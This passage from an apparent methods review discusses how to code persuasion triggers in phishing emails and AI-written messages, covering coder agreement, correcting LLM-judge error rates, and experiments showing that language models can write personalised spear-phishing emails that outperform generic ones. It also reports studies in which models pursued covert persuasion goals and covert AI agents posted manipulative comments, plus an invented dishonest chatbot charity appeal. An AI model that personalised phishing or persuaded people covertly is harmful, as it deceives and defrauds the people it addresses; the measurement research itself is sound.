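The scarcity label covers both true and false claims. The cue that Akbulut and colleagues call "false urgency or scarcity" doesn't separate them either, despite its name. Its definition requires only that the model press someone to decide by stressing a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity, so a message about a real deadline could qualify. Some of their other definitions depend on facts that a coder often can't check from the text alone. A false promise must be highly unlikely to come true, and an appeal to fear must exaggerate or invent a danger.

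It would be better to record the appeal first and then answer three more questions about it:

- **Truth.** Is the claim true, false or impossible to determine? Coders need a sheet of facts for this. In an experiment, the researchers can write one because they invented the situation. For records of real conversations, the answer will often be that nobody can tell.
- **Disclosure.** Does the reader know who is behind the message and what they want? In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model had a covert goal even when its instructions told it not to deceive anyone. A response could therefore contain nothing but true statements and still hide its purpose.
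- **Relevance.** If the claim were true, should it matter to someone making this decision? The date when a tax return is due matters to someone deciding when to file. The number of neighbours who have already filed doesn't.

These answers should be recorded separately from the trigger score and from one another. A researcher can then test whether a false deadline works as well as a true one, which is the expected result if readers can't tell the two apart.

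### Why studies disagree about the commonest principle

Akbar found that authority was the most common principle in 207 phishing emails reported in the Netherlands in 2013, whatever kind of organisation the sender imitated. Ferreira and colleagues found that liking was the most common in 52 emails from their own inboxes and from examples posted online. Consistency and scarcity were the most common in the bank's emails. Lawall (2025), in *Quantifying Persuasion*, found scarcity most often in 300 samples from ten types of phishing attack. Longtchi and colleagues, who included spam and other scams among their 1,036 emails, found that attention-grabbing and impersonation were both more common than any of Cialdini's principles.

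Zielinska and colleagues suspect that the sources of the emails explain part of the disagreement between Akbar and Ferreira. Their own collection supports this, since it came from universities and 57% of its emails claimed to be from an educational institution. The mix of claimed senders also changed between 2010 and 2015, with more fake universities and fewer fake banks, so even a correct ranking may become outdated.

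Definitions probably matter as much. Suppose an email warns readers that they will lose access to an account. Van der Heijden and Allodi use a warning like this to illustrate scarcity. Zielinska and colleagues count a penalty for not complying as authority in their questionnaire, and Khadka classifies a notice that an account is already deactivated as deception. Three teams using these different definitions could read the same emails and each rank a different category first.

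The research question also affects which principles a study finds most prominent. In *An Analysis of Social Engineering Principles in Effective Phishing*, Ferreira and Lenzini (2015) started from features that earlier research had linked to successful phishing, and concluded that these mostly relied on principles such as authority and distraction. Ferreira's other study from the same year put liking first.

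AI-written advice can look quite different from any of these collections. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, had a simulated user tell 20 language models about feeling drawn from one religion, or from atheism or agnosticism, to another. They took 28 of the answers, four for each point on a seven-point scale from strong discouragement to strong encouragement. Six people rated these answers and highlighted the passages that influenced their ratings, and one author matched the passages to Cialdini's principles.

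| Principle | Answers that used it, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 23 |
| Authority | 17 |
| Social proof | 9 |
| Liking | 7 |
| Reciprocity, scarcity and unity | 0 |

These figures add up to 56 labels, an average of two per answer, so allowing only one label per text would have lost half of them. They don't show how often models use each principle in general, because the sample deliberately included as many extreme answers as moderate ones, and only one person assigned the principles. That person also defined consistency broadly, to include both answers that presented the new faith as a continuation of the user's existing values and suggestions to read a text or attend a service first. Advice to start small is often just sensible, and under the definitions above it would count only if the model later cited the first step as a reason to take a bigger one.

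The absence of scarcity is easier to believe, since nobody faces a deadline to convert. But it makes results from phishing harder to reuse, because scarcity is among the most common principles there. If no answer contains scarcity, even a perfect estimate of its effect can't help predict which answers persuade people.

### One charity appeal, coded twice

Here is an invented message from a chatbot:

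> I'm an AI assistant raising money for the Friends of Alder Lane Library, who buy books for the children's room. You gave £10 last spring, and it paid for two picture books. This year 140 of your neighbours have already given. A local bookshop will match every gift that arrives by Sunday. You can give once or set up a direct debit.

In the honest version, all of this is true and every penny goes to the library. The dishonest version has exactly the same words but different facts:

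| Sentence | Labels | Facts in the dishonest version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | none | The firm that runs the chatbot keeps half of each gift |
| Last year's gift | consistency, personal detail, evidence | True |
| The neighbours | social proof | Nine people have given |
| The bookshop | scarcity, evidence | No bookshop has offered anything |
| How to pay | none | True |

The bookshop sentence gets two labels because it contains two appeals. The deadline is an appeal to scarcity, and the doubling of the gift is a good reason to give even without a deadline. The last sentence gets no label, though it contains two of the bank's scarcity words.

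Both versions score 1 for consistency, social proof and scarcity, and 0 for the other four principles. They differ only on the additional questions. In the dishonest version, the claims about the neighbours and the bookshop are false, and the message hides who benefits. The answers on relevance are the same for both. A matched gift is useful to know about, but the number of neighbours who have given is weak evidence of whether the library needs more books, so even the honest appeal contains a trigger that does little to inform the reader.

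If the chatbot added that children would go without bedtime stories because of people who ignored its message, coders would mark guilt. The scores for Cialdini's principles would stay the same, so a model that used only those scores would predict the same number of donations.

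## Applying the codes and checking their accuracy

The library appeal is easy to code because each sentence either makes a plain appeal or makes none. Most real messages are less clear, and two people using the same definitions will sometimes label them differently. Researchers need to know how often that happens for each principle before they use the labels to predict anything. They need to know the same about the model judge, the language model that will probably do most of the labelling, since few teams can pay people to read thousands of conversations.

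### Coding by hand

Coders first practise on messages that won't count towards the results. They label a few dozen, compare their answers, and rewrite any definition that caused disagreement. Then they label a new set without seeing one another's labels. They also shouldn't know which model wrote a message, what instructions it had, or whether the reader complied. A coder who knows that a message raised a lot of money will probably find more triggers in it.

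Researchers should measure agreement before the coders discuss their differences, because discussion raises the scores. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) cites agreement scores from an earlier collection of propaganda, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators marking phrases scored between 0.30 and 0.34 at first, and between 0.42 and 0.76 after consolidating their work with a third annotator. The first scores are the better guide to whether a new coder could apply the definitions, because the later ones describe the final labels.

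Researchers then test a model judge against the settled labels, using messages that played no part in writing its instructions. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) used a model to find appeals to cognitive biases in comments that covert AI agents had posted during a discontinued field experiment. The model agreed with one human rater on 94.7% of labels and with the other on 96.0%. But the researchers had revised their categories after looking at the same test set, so the paper treats these figures as an upper bound.

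### Agreement on rare triggers

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of messages to which two coders give the same label, but it is nearly useless for a rare trigger. Suppose two coders look for reciprocity in 100 messages. Each marks two, and they have one in common. They agree on that one and on the 97 that neither marked, so their agreement is 98%. If each had picked two messages at random, they would still have agreed on about 96%.

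Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement. P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each coder marked messages at random but at their own usual rate. Here P<sub>e</sub> is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

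The same thing happens in real data. For *BAIT* (2026), two annotators searched 50 news articles for triggers of nine cognitive biases, including the bandwagon effect, which is close to social proof. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 records of how organisations and governments responded to AI incidents.

| Category | Both marked it | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Agreement | Kappa |
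|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity (invented example) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97 | 98% | 0.49 |
| Bandwagon effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 44 | 90% | 0.23 |
| Conflict-of-interest protections | 1 | 2 | 7 | 290 | 97% | 0.17 |
| Court and police interventions | 50 | 5 | 3 | 242 | 97% | 0.91 |

The last two categories have the same percentage agreement. But the annotators mostly found the same court cases, while they both marked only one of the ten records that either had marked for conflicts of interest.

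Kappa is unstable when there are so few examples. If the two coders in the invented example had marked the same two messages, kappa would be 1, and if they had marked none in common, it would be slightly below zero. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) mentions 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts recommend 0.80. Neither threshold is very informative if a single message can determine whether the coders meet it.

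*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, a measure that stays high when nearly all the answers are the same. AC1 would be about 0.98 for the invented example, which seems too high because the coders disagreed about two of the three messages that either of them had marked. Publishing the four counts for each principle, as in the table, is more informative. An average over all the principles can hide poor agreement on one of them. *BAIT*, for example, has an average kappa of 0.53, more than twice the figure for the bandwagon effect.

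More examples would help, but finding them takes a lot of reading. Khadka found too little social proof in 200 phishing emails to draw any conclusions about its use. If a trigger appears in 2% of messages, coders have to read about 1,500 random messages to find 30 examples. A model can pick out likely examples, but coders still need to read a random sample to find the ones it missed.

### What three validation efforts established

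In the bank study, the second author re-coded 20 of the 99 hand-labelled emails without seeing the first author's labels, but had to work from machine translations, which may have lost some of the tone. Van der Heijden and Allodi don't report how often their labels matched. Even if they did, 20 emails would be few for checking each principle, since a principle used in one email in ten would appear in only about two of them. The accuracy figures for their topic model combine all six principles and measure how well it reproduced one person's judgement.

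Google DeepMind's check was much larger. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations on 499 model turns. That is about 11 per turn, or little more than one for each of their eight cues. Their judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but only 57.3% of the time on a harder set.

Neither figure is a fair estimate for ordinary conversations. The clear examples were easy. The harder set consisted of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it included no obvious negatives and couldn't reveal cues which that version had missed. Experts relabelled a small part of this set, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level. It was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is closer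 to expert opinion than laypeople are. That may be true, but 0.15 is very low, which suggests that hard cases of manipulation have no settled answer yet. The published results pool all eight cues, so there is no accuracy figure for guilt or false urgency alone.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* gives an accuracy figure for each principle in an appendix. Two annotators each checked a classifier's answers on 50 messages written by AI persuaders, making 600 judgements in all. Overall, they judged 87.3% of the answers correct.

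| Principle | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|
| Social proof | 91% |
| Authority | 90% |
| Consistency (called commitment) | 90% |
| Scarcity | 89% |
| Reciprocity | 83% |
| Liking | 81% |

The annotators didn't know which model had written a message, but they could see the classifier's answer and only had to mark it right or wrong. This is easier than labelling from scratch, but annotators may accept any plausible answer. The classifier found reciprocity in 16.5% of messages. If that is close to the true rate, always answering "absent" would be about as accurate for reciprocity as the classifier was. The paper reports that "present" answers were correct nearly as often as "absent" ones (86.2% against 88.2%), but those figures combine all six principles.

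*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with this kind of check. An expert confirmed 84 of 100 labels that a model had given to requests for charitable donations. But when three models independently labelled all 10,600 such turns, the kappa between any two models was only 0.38 to 0.54.

A better test compares the judge's agreement with a person to the agreement between two people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses using the judge's codebook, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing either set of labels. For what happened to the disputed claim, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. The judge agreed with the first expert about as well as the second expert did, so a better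 model might not help much unless the definitions improved too.

Agreement between two models is not a substitute for this test, since models may agree partly because they make the same mistakes. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two models labelling persuasion strategies reached a kappa of 0.817, while two people reached 0.660. One of those models, GPT-5.1, had a kappa of 0.570 with one person and 0.735 with the other.

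### Correcting a measured rate

Researchers can correct the rate at which a judge finds a trigger if they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of messages containing the trigger that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of messages without the trigger that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags scarcity in 20% of messages. The flags include 80% of the messages that use scarcity and 10% of those that don't. If the true rate is θ, then:

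0.20 = 0.8θ + 0.1(1 − θ)

Solving this gives θ = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 messages, about 143 use scarcity. The judge finds 114 of them and wrongly flags 86 others, which makes 200. The general formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

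Sometimes the correction hardly matters. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which looked for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, corrected its observed rate only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because missed flaws and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

The corrected rate is often much less certain than it looks. If researchers had estimated the specificity of 0.9 from 100 messages without scarcity, it could easily be off by 0.06 in either direction, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 6% to 21%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would become an error of five points in the corrected rate.

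Rare triggers are also hard to measure accurately. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a category that is present in 0.1% of cases. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of the other cases will nearly double the measured rate. A judge that flags nothing gives a measured rate of zero, but *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that this puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people check some of the messages.

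The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the test messages as on the messages of interest. Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that this can fail. Their accuracy, precision and recall on clear examples imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of the negatives. But in synthetic conversations where the model had no instruction to persuade, the judge flagged only 1.9% of responses for any of the eight cues. Its false-positive rate must have been lower there, so a correction using the 5% figure would put the estimated rate of cues below zero.

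### How coding errors distort effects on compliance

A corrected rate doesn't show which messages the judge got wrong, so it can't fix the individual labels that go into a regression. Suppose 30% of people comply when a message uses scarcity and 20% when it doesn't. In the example, only 57% of the messages the judge flagged use scarcity, so compliance among them averages about 26%. Among the unflagged messages, it is just over 20%. The apparent effect is therefore little more than 5 percentage points, compared with a true effect of 10.

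Errors unrelated to compliance shrink the effect in this way, but errors related to it can create an effect where none exists. For example, a judge that sees the user's "OK, I'll donate" may be more likely to find triggers in the messages before it. Researchers should therefore remove anything that reveals the outcome, but keep the earlier turns, which judges and coders still need.

A few labeling errors can erase a small effect. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a difference of 2.3 percentage points between two conditions with 300 labels each. Changing seven of the 600 labels would bring it to zero.

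*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined how often model-made labels led researchers to find false effects, miss real ones or get an effect's direction wrong. At least one combination of model and prompt gave a wrong conclusion for up to 96.3% of the hypotheses, depending on which models and prompts researchers could choose from. Another combination usually gave the correct conclusion, but researchers couldn't tell which without human labels. They should therefore choose the judge and its instructions before looking at the compliance data, and have people code a random sample of the messages to check whether the effect also appears with human labels.

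### Judges reading AI-written text

A judge may treat text from its own model family differently. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to answers from other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The models it tested are now old, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites newer work that found the same preference when judges scored answers against written criteria, which is closer to using a codebook. A judge that favors its own family's style might also be less likely to label it manipulative, but these studies tested only ratings of quality.

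A judge model that gives its own answers higher scores may be right that they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with a separate standard of quality. Researchers coding triggers can do something similar by measuring the judge's errors against human labels, separately for each model that wrote messages. Suppose two models both use scarcity in 40% of their messages, and the judge misses 10% of the cases from one and 30% from the other. With no false alarms, the measured rates would be 36% and 28%. In *Belief Cascades*, the GPT-5-mini classifier was about equally accurate on GPT messages (86.3%) and Gemini messages (88.3%). This is reassuring, but the check covered only 25 messages from each family.

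Using judges from several model families helps, but the voting rule also matters. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) kept a label only if all its model judges agreed on it, partly because the judges disagreed more than people did about the more subjective strategies. Requiring unanimity removes many false alarms but misses more real cases. If three judges each found 80% of cases and made their errors independently, all three would find the same case only 51% of the time.

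A judge that works in one subject area may not work in another. Akbulut and colleagues had tested theirs on public policy, so they didn't use it on their finance and health conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured its judge's errors on pairs of scientific reviews that included AI-written ones, then used those error rates to correct its results for pairs written only by people. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over plausible but untested. In *When Agents Persuade*, software trained on an existing propaganda collection agreed well with people about loaded language in AI-written text, moderately about appeals to fear, and poorly about attempts to sow doubt. A single accuracy figure for a new subject could therefore hide a failure on one principle.

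Chatbots also write long messages, which receive more codes. Some of the extra codes are correct, since a longer message has room for more appeals, but others are errors. If a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly finding scarcity in any one passage, it will wrongly flag about 10% of five-passage messages and 33% of 20-passage ones. Its specificity for whole messages therefore depends on their length, so a figure from short emails will give the wrong correction for long chatbot replies. Researchers should measure the judge's errors on messages of similar length and report triggers per 100 words as well as per message.

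Researchers can also compare texts directly. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, had several annotators compare short texts with rewrites by a language model and rate which version used more persuasive language. Both versions cover the same subject, so topic affects the ratings less, and researchers can keep the lengths similar. But the result is a single score for persuasive language, so it can't show whether a rewrite added scarcity or authority.

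## Testing the triggers on other phishing emails, including AI-written ones

Van der Heijden and Allodi could only study emails that fraudsters had already sent, so they couldn't add a deadline to an email and see whether more people clicked. Other researchers write the phishing emails themselves. They send harmless versions to employees or students, or show them to volunteers, and compare the responses. These experiments often disagree about which principles work, though they should roughly agree if trigger scores carried over from one collection of phishing emails to another.

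### What counts as falling for an email

Some of the disagreement may come from studies measuring different things. Hable (2024), in *Contextual Influences on Phishing Susceptibility*, points out that some researchers count everyone who clicks the link, while others count only those who then enter login details on the fake site. Others record no real behaviour and ask volunteers whether a link looks safe or whether they would click it.

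Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, reviewed 48 papers on experiments in which researchers sent phishing emails to people's ordinary inboxes. On average, 21% of recipients did what the email asked, but the rate depended on the request:

| What the researchers recorded | Average share of recipients |
|---|---|
| Clicking a link | 24% |
| Giving a password or other credentials | 21% |
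| Giving other sensitive information | 19% |
| Opening an attachment (one study) | 6% |
| Running a program | 2% |

The averages in the first two rows come from different sets of experiments, so they don't show that nearly everyone who clicks also gives a password. In four studies that seem to have recorded both clicking and running a program, 11% of people clicked and 5% ran the program.

The length of the experiment matters too. In *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*, Lin, Rocha and colleagues (2019) sent 158 internet users one simulated phishing email a day for 21 days, and 43% fell for at least one. If each of those people had clicked only once, the rate per email would have been about 2%. Some clicked more than once, so the true rate was higher, but the 43% still isn't comparable with the review's 21%.

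People can also act differently from how they say they would. Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks*, reported early results from what seems to be the same experiment. At the end, users rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to click on similar emails. Older users rated themselves 1.96 on average and younger users 2.30, yet older women had been the most susceptible group.

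The bank's figures are different again, because they count clicks rather than the share of recipients who clicked. An email that reached 50,000 customers and fooled one in a thousand would get 50 clicks, the same as an email that reached 500 and fooled one in ten. Most field experiments measure the share, which is closer to what a trigger could affect.

Even with one measure, rates vary widely. In one study that Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed, a credit card scam fooled 0.3% of recipients and a course registration scam fooled 37%. They also compared pairs of emails sent under otherwise similar conditions. Emails with an established deceptive tactic, such as an appeal to authority, fooled 2.6 times as many people as emails without one. Adapting an email to its recipients multiplied the rate by 1.5, and a better story multiplied it by 5.9.

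The figure for the story is inflated because the reviewers always divided the more successful scam's rate by the less successful one's. Even two copies of the same email would usually give a ratio above 1 this way. The 2.6 figure is encouraging for trigger scores, but it comes from only eight comparisons and pools different tactics, so we can't tell from it which principles are worth counting.

### Which principles work best

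The experiments conflict most sharply over authority. For *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014) sent phishing messages to more than 2,600 people. Recipients were more vulnerable to techniques that left them feeling free to choose, and less vulnerable to ones that relied on an invented shared experience. *Breaching the Human Firewall* (Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues, 2015) reports that authority was the least effective technique in that experiment, but the most effective in one by Halevi and colleagues.

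In a laboratory study, Butavicius and colleagues showed 12 emails to 121 Australian students and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that it was okay to click on the link. Four of the emails were genuine, four were ordinary phishing, and four were spear phishing, which had the same text as the genuine emails but a malicious link. In each set, one email used authority, one used scarcity, one used social proof, and one used none of these.

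Links in the authority emails got the highest ratings, about 0.3 points above links in the scarcity and social proof emails. But they were only 0.2 points above links in the emails with no trigger, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Authority's top rank among the triggers therefore doesn't show that it works better than using no trigger.

Participants judged links in the ordinary phishing emails safest when the emails contained no trigger. Butavicius and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to resist these appeals, or that an appeal from a sender who knows nothing about the reader makes the fraud easier to spot. In either case, a trigger could make one email more successful and another less so.

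*Predicting susceptibility to social influence in phishing emails* (Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues, 2019) describes a later role-play with 985 people that produced a different order. Consistency and reciprocity worked best, and scarcity and social proof worst. This conflicts with the bank's results, in which reciprocity words went with fewer clicks and social proof words with more.

The order can also depend on the reader's age. In an experiment by Oliveira and colleagues, users aged 18 to 37 were most susceptible to scarcity and users aged 62 to 89 to reciprocation, while authority worked on both groups. A company with mostly young staff and a charity with mostly retired volunteers would need different coefficients.

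Oliveira and colleagues' labels may also be part of the problem. As an example of authority, they print an email from a supposed county official who says that someone in custody has named the reader as an emergency contact. The email gives the reader two days to respond, so under the codebook above it also uses scarcity, and a click on it may not be due to authority alone.

Larger samples of employees don't solve this. *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* related ratings of authority and urgency in nine simulated emails to clicks among 62,000 employees, and found that authority cues increased clicking. The large sample allowed very precise measurement of each email's click rate, but there were still only nine emails from which to learn what makes one succeed. If the emails with authority cues also happened to have better stories, testing more employees would not have revealed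 it.

Assigning emails at random does not remove this limitation. *Response to a phishing attack* describes a trial at a financial institution in which each employee got one of five emails, each using a different persuasion strategy. Response rates differed significantly. Random assignment makes the five groups of employees comparable, but the emails may still differ in ways other than strategy. To separate a strategy's effect from that of a particular email, researchers need several emails for each strategy.

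The emails in *Creative Persuasion* were more varied because participants wrote them. Emails with an authoritative tone or a sender posing as a friend were among the most successful, and offers of a deal were among the least. Deadlines predicted neither success nor failure. This counts against any trigger score that relies on scarcity, though participants may have used deadlines less skilfully than fraudsters do.

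### The effect of the topic

A deadline for filing a tax return makes sense, while a deadline for filling in an optional survey is a little odd. Raywood-Burke, Jones and Morgan (2023), in *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, tested whether the topic changes what a trigger does. They asked 271 people in the UK to imagine being an employee of a technology company and to say whether they would respond to each of 30 emails. The emails covered five topics, and each topic came in six versions. Four of the versions appear here, with the share of people who said they would respond:

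| Topic | No trigger | Authority | Urgency | Limited quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference invitation | 24.4% | 69.7% | 38.0% | 35.8% |
| Invoice | 83.0% | 84.9% | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| Losing access to an account | 36.9% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 46.5% |
| Pay or leave | 51.3% | 70.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |
| Survey | 46.9% | 69.0% | 25.1% | 21.4% |

Authority nearly tripled the response to the conference invitation but barely changed the response to the invoice, which most people would have answered anyway. Urgency raised the response to the email about pay by 26 percentage points and lowered the response to the survey by 22 points. Van der Heijden and Allodi's model has only one coefficient for scarcity, so it would have to be wrong for at least one of these two emails.

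In a rough calculation from the published percentages, topic alone accounts for about 70% of the variation in response rates between the 30 emails, and the choice of triggers alone for about 11%. The remaining 19% depends on the particular combination of topic and triggers, including any quirks of wording, since each combination had only one email. Topic alone would therefore have predicted an email's response rate much better than triggers alone. The exact shares would change with other topics, and the rates are based on stated responses rather than clicks.

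Authority still raised the average response across the five topics from 48.5% to 67.5%, but using more triggers didn't reliably help. For the email about pay, urgency and limited quantity each got a response above 76% on its own, while the version with both got 57.9%. At the bank, emails with more principles had got more clicks, perhaps because they were also longer or came from more careful fraudsters.

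Topic also matters when researchers record real clicks. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers 95 simulated campaigns and nearly 3 million emails. The median click rate was 18.6% for emails about IT and 12.2% for those about office matters. Raters agreed well on topic (kappa 0.746), so topic is easy to add to a trigger score and a sensible baseline to compare that score with.

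The same data give a reason to expect any coefficients to become less accurate over time. The median click rate was 25.1% in an institution's first five campaigns and 13.4% after its tenth. Some of this drop may reflect the year or the choice of emails, but a model fitted to the early campaigns would probably have overestimated clicks in the later ones.

### The Phish Scale

Researchers at NIST developed the Phish Scale, another way to predict clicks, for organisations that send simulated phishing emails to their staff. A 5% click rate is reassuring if the email was hard to recognise as phishing but disappointing if it was crude, so these organisations need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the clicks.

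Raters first count the visible cues that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes, a generic greeting or a sender's address that doesn't match the name. They then judge how well the story fits the recipients' work, for example whether it imitates a real workplace process or coincides with something going on at the time. An email with few cues and a close fit is rated very difficult to detect, and the organisation should expect more people to click on it.

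The Phish Scale's list of cues includes urgent language and limited-time offers because people can learn to spot them as warning signs. Adding a deadline therefore makes an email easier to detect according to the Phish Scale, but more likely to be clicked according to the bank's model. Each can be right for some emails. In Raywood-Burke and colleagues' results, urgency made the email about pay more effective and the survey email less effective.

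The other half of the scale, the fit with people's work, has support from NIST's own workplace exercises. Greene, Steves and colleagues (2018), in *User Context*, drew on 4.5 years of these exercises and proposed that the recipient's context helps explain who clicks. Sommestad and Karlzén describe a test with an email about a missed voice call. People who had missed a call found the email more believable than people who knew they hadn't. Both groups read the same words, so any score that uses only the text would make the same prediction for both.

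Scoring triggers is more practical than judging fit because the rater needs only the email. Judging fit also requires knowing something about the recipients, which is feasible for an employer but harder for a bank with 8 million customers. Even a bank could use some such information, such as whether it is currently replacing cards.

### AI-written emails in real inboxes

Language models can do what most mass phishing does not, which is to fit each email to its reader. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, provided early evidence that this works. Their 101 participants, recruited mainly around universities, had signed up to receive what they thought were targeted marketing emails. The researchers divided them into four groups:

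- 12% clicked on a control email adapted from ordinary spam
- 54% clicked on an email by human experts
- 54% clicked on emails that a model had written after an automated search for information about each person
- 56% clicked on such emails when a person had also helped

The models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far behind the best ones. The result is still interesting because the human experts sent everyone in their group the same email about a research collaboration, and it did as well as the individually tailored emails. But each group had only about 25 people, so a difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

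The experiment can't show whether the triggers mattered. Heiding and colleagues put Cialdini's principles into the models' instructions, and the human experts used them too, but both sets of emails were also written to be credible and relevant, which may be why some succeeded.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. A week before the first phishing email, the university told everyone that an exercise was coming, which probably kept the click rates down. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of the people who received them, emails that models had personalised from 10.0%, and emails that a person had personalised from 24.2%. (The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, like the other two figures, it is 10.4%.)

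For generic emails that go to everyone, changing the writer from a person to a model doesn't seem to change the click rate much. A model-written survey invitation had a click rate of 3.7%, and a human-written password reset had 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues also cite an earlier university experiment in which model-written emails could match human-written ones.

The effect of personalisation is harder to read from the headline figures, because the groups contained different kinds of people. The researchers could personalise emails only for employees about whom they had found information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees about whom they had found nothing. They did send generic emails to 600 people with public information as a check, which allows a fairer comparison:

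| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by models | Generic, model-written | Generic, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Low | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| High | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with public information, click rates averaged about 5.9% for the generic emails and 10.4% for the personalised ones. Personalisation was therefore about 1.8 times as effective, rather than the 2.7 times that Czybik and colleagues report. The 1.8 figure is rough because the 600 people produced few clicks, but it comes from comparing more similar groups.

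Personalisation hardly helped with the people for whom the most information was available. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and strayed from the concrete details. But the measured share of the profile that appeared in the email was only slightly lower for long profiles (a median of 17%) than for the others (18%). People with long public profiles may simply get more unsolicited invitations and be warier of them.

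The personalised emails also differed in topic: they were mostly about things like conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. Since topic made such a difference in Raywood-Burke and colleagues' experiment, it may explain some of the personalised emails' advantage. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that topics and senders could have influenced the clicks.

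The human-personalised emails are a better match for the model-personalised ones because both sets used the same sender identities and similar topics. The 24.2% is uncertain because it comes from 99 delivered emails by one senior researcher with expertise in phishing, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The researchers used small models that they ran on their own hardware. Today's best models would probably come closer to the human rate or exceed it.

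Czybik and colleagues didn't code the triggers, so it's unclear whether the human author used more of them or chose better details. In a survey of people who had clicked, those who had received model-personalised emails reported little pressure to click, which suggests that these emails worked without much urgency. However, only 19 people completed the survey across all types of email.

### Separating triggers from personal fit

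If personalised emails also use certain triggers more often, a trigger score can appear to predict clicks even when only personalisation affects them. Suppose 10% of people click on personalised emails and 4% on generic ones, and authority has no effect. If there are equal numbers of each, and 80% of the personalised emails and 20% of the generic ones use authority, the average click rate will be 8.8% for emails with authority and 5.2% for those without it. A regression that included only triggers would attribute this difference of 3.6 percentage points to authority, although personalisation caused it.

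In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked at personalisation more closely. They asked 180 American workers for details about their jobs, which GPT-4o used to write eight simulated phishing emails for each person. The emails had four levels of personalisation. The first used only the workplace, the second added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker and a shared project. The workers knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

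In 1,436 evaluations, each additional level raised the convincingness rating by 2.4 points and the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%. The odds roughly double over the three steps from the lowest level to the highest. For example, if 20% of people would choose to open the link at the lowest level, about 34% would at the highest.

That average hides effects in both directions. When people explained their ratings, details that matched their role and routine made an email more credible. Wrong or vague details made them suspicious, as did a request sent through a channel their workplace wouldn't use for that purpose. Counting personal details would therefore be a poor measure of fit, much as counting scarcity words is a poor measure of urgency. A coder would also need to know whether the details are right, which often only the recipient knows.

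The model also chose the sender, tone and persuasion strategy for each email. Emails from a named person who mentioned the coworker got higher ratings than emails from a department, but Francia and colleagues noticed this afterwards and hadn't assigned the senders at random. Giving the model a coworker's name may have changed which triggers it used, so the 28% may include some of the triggers' effect.

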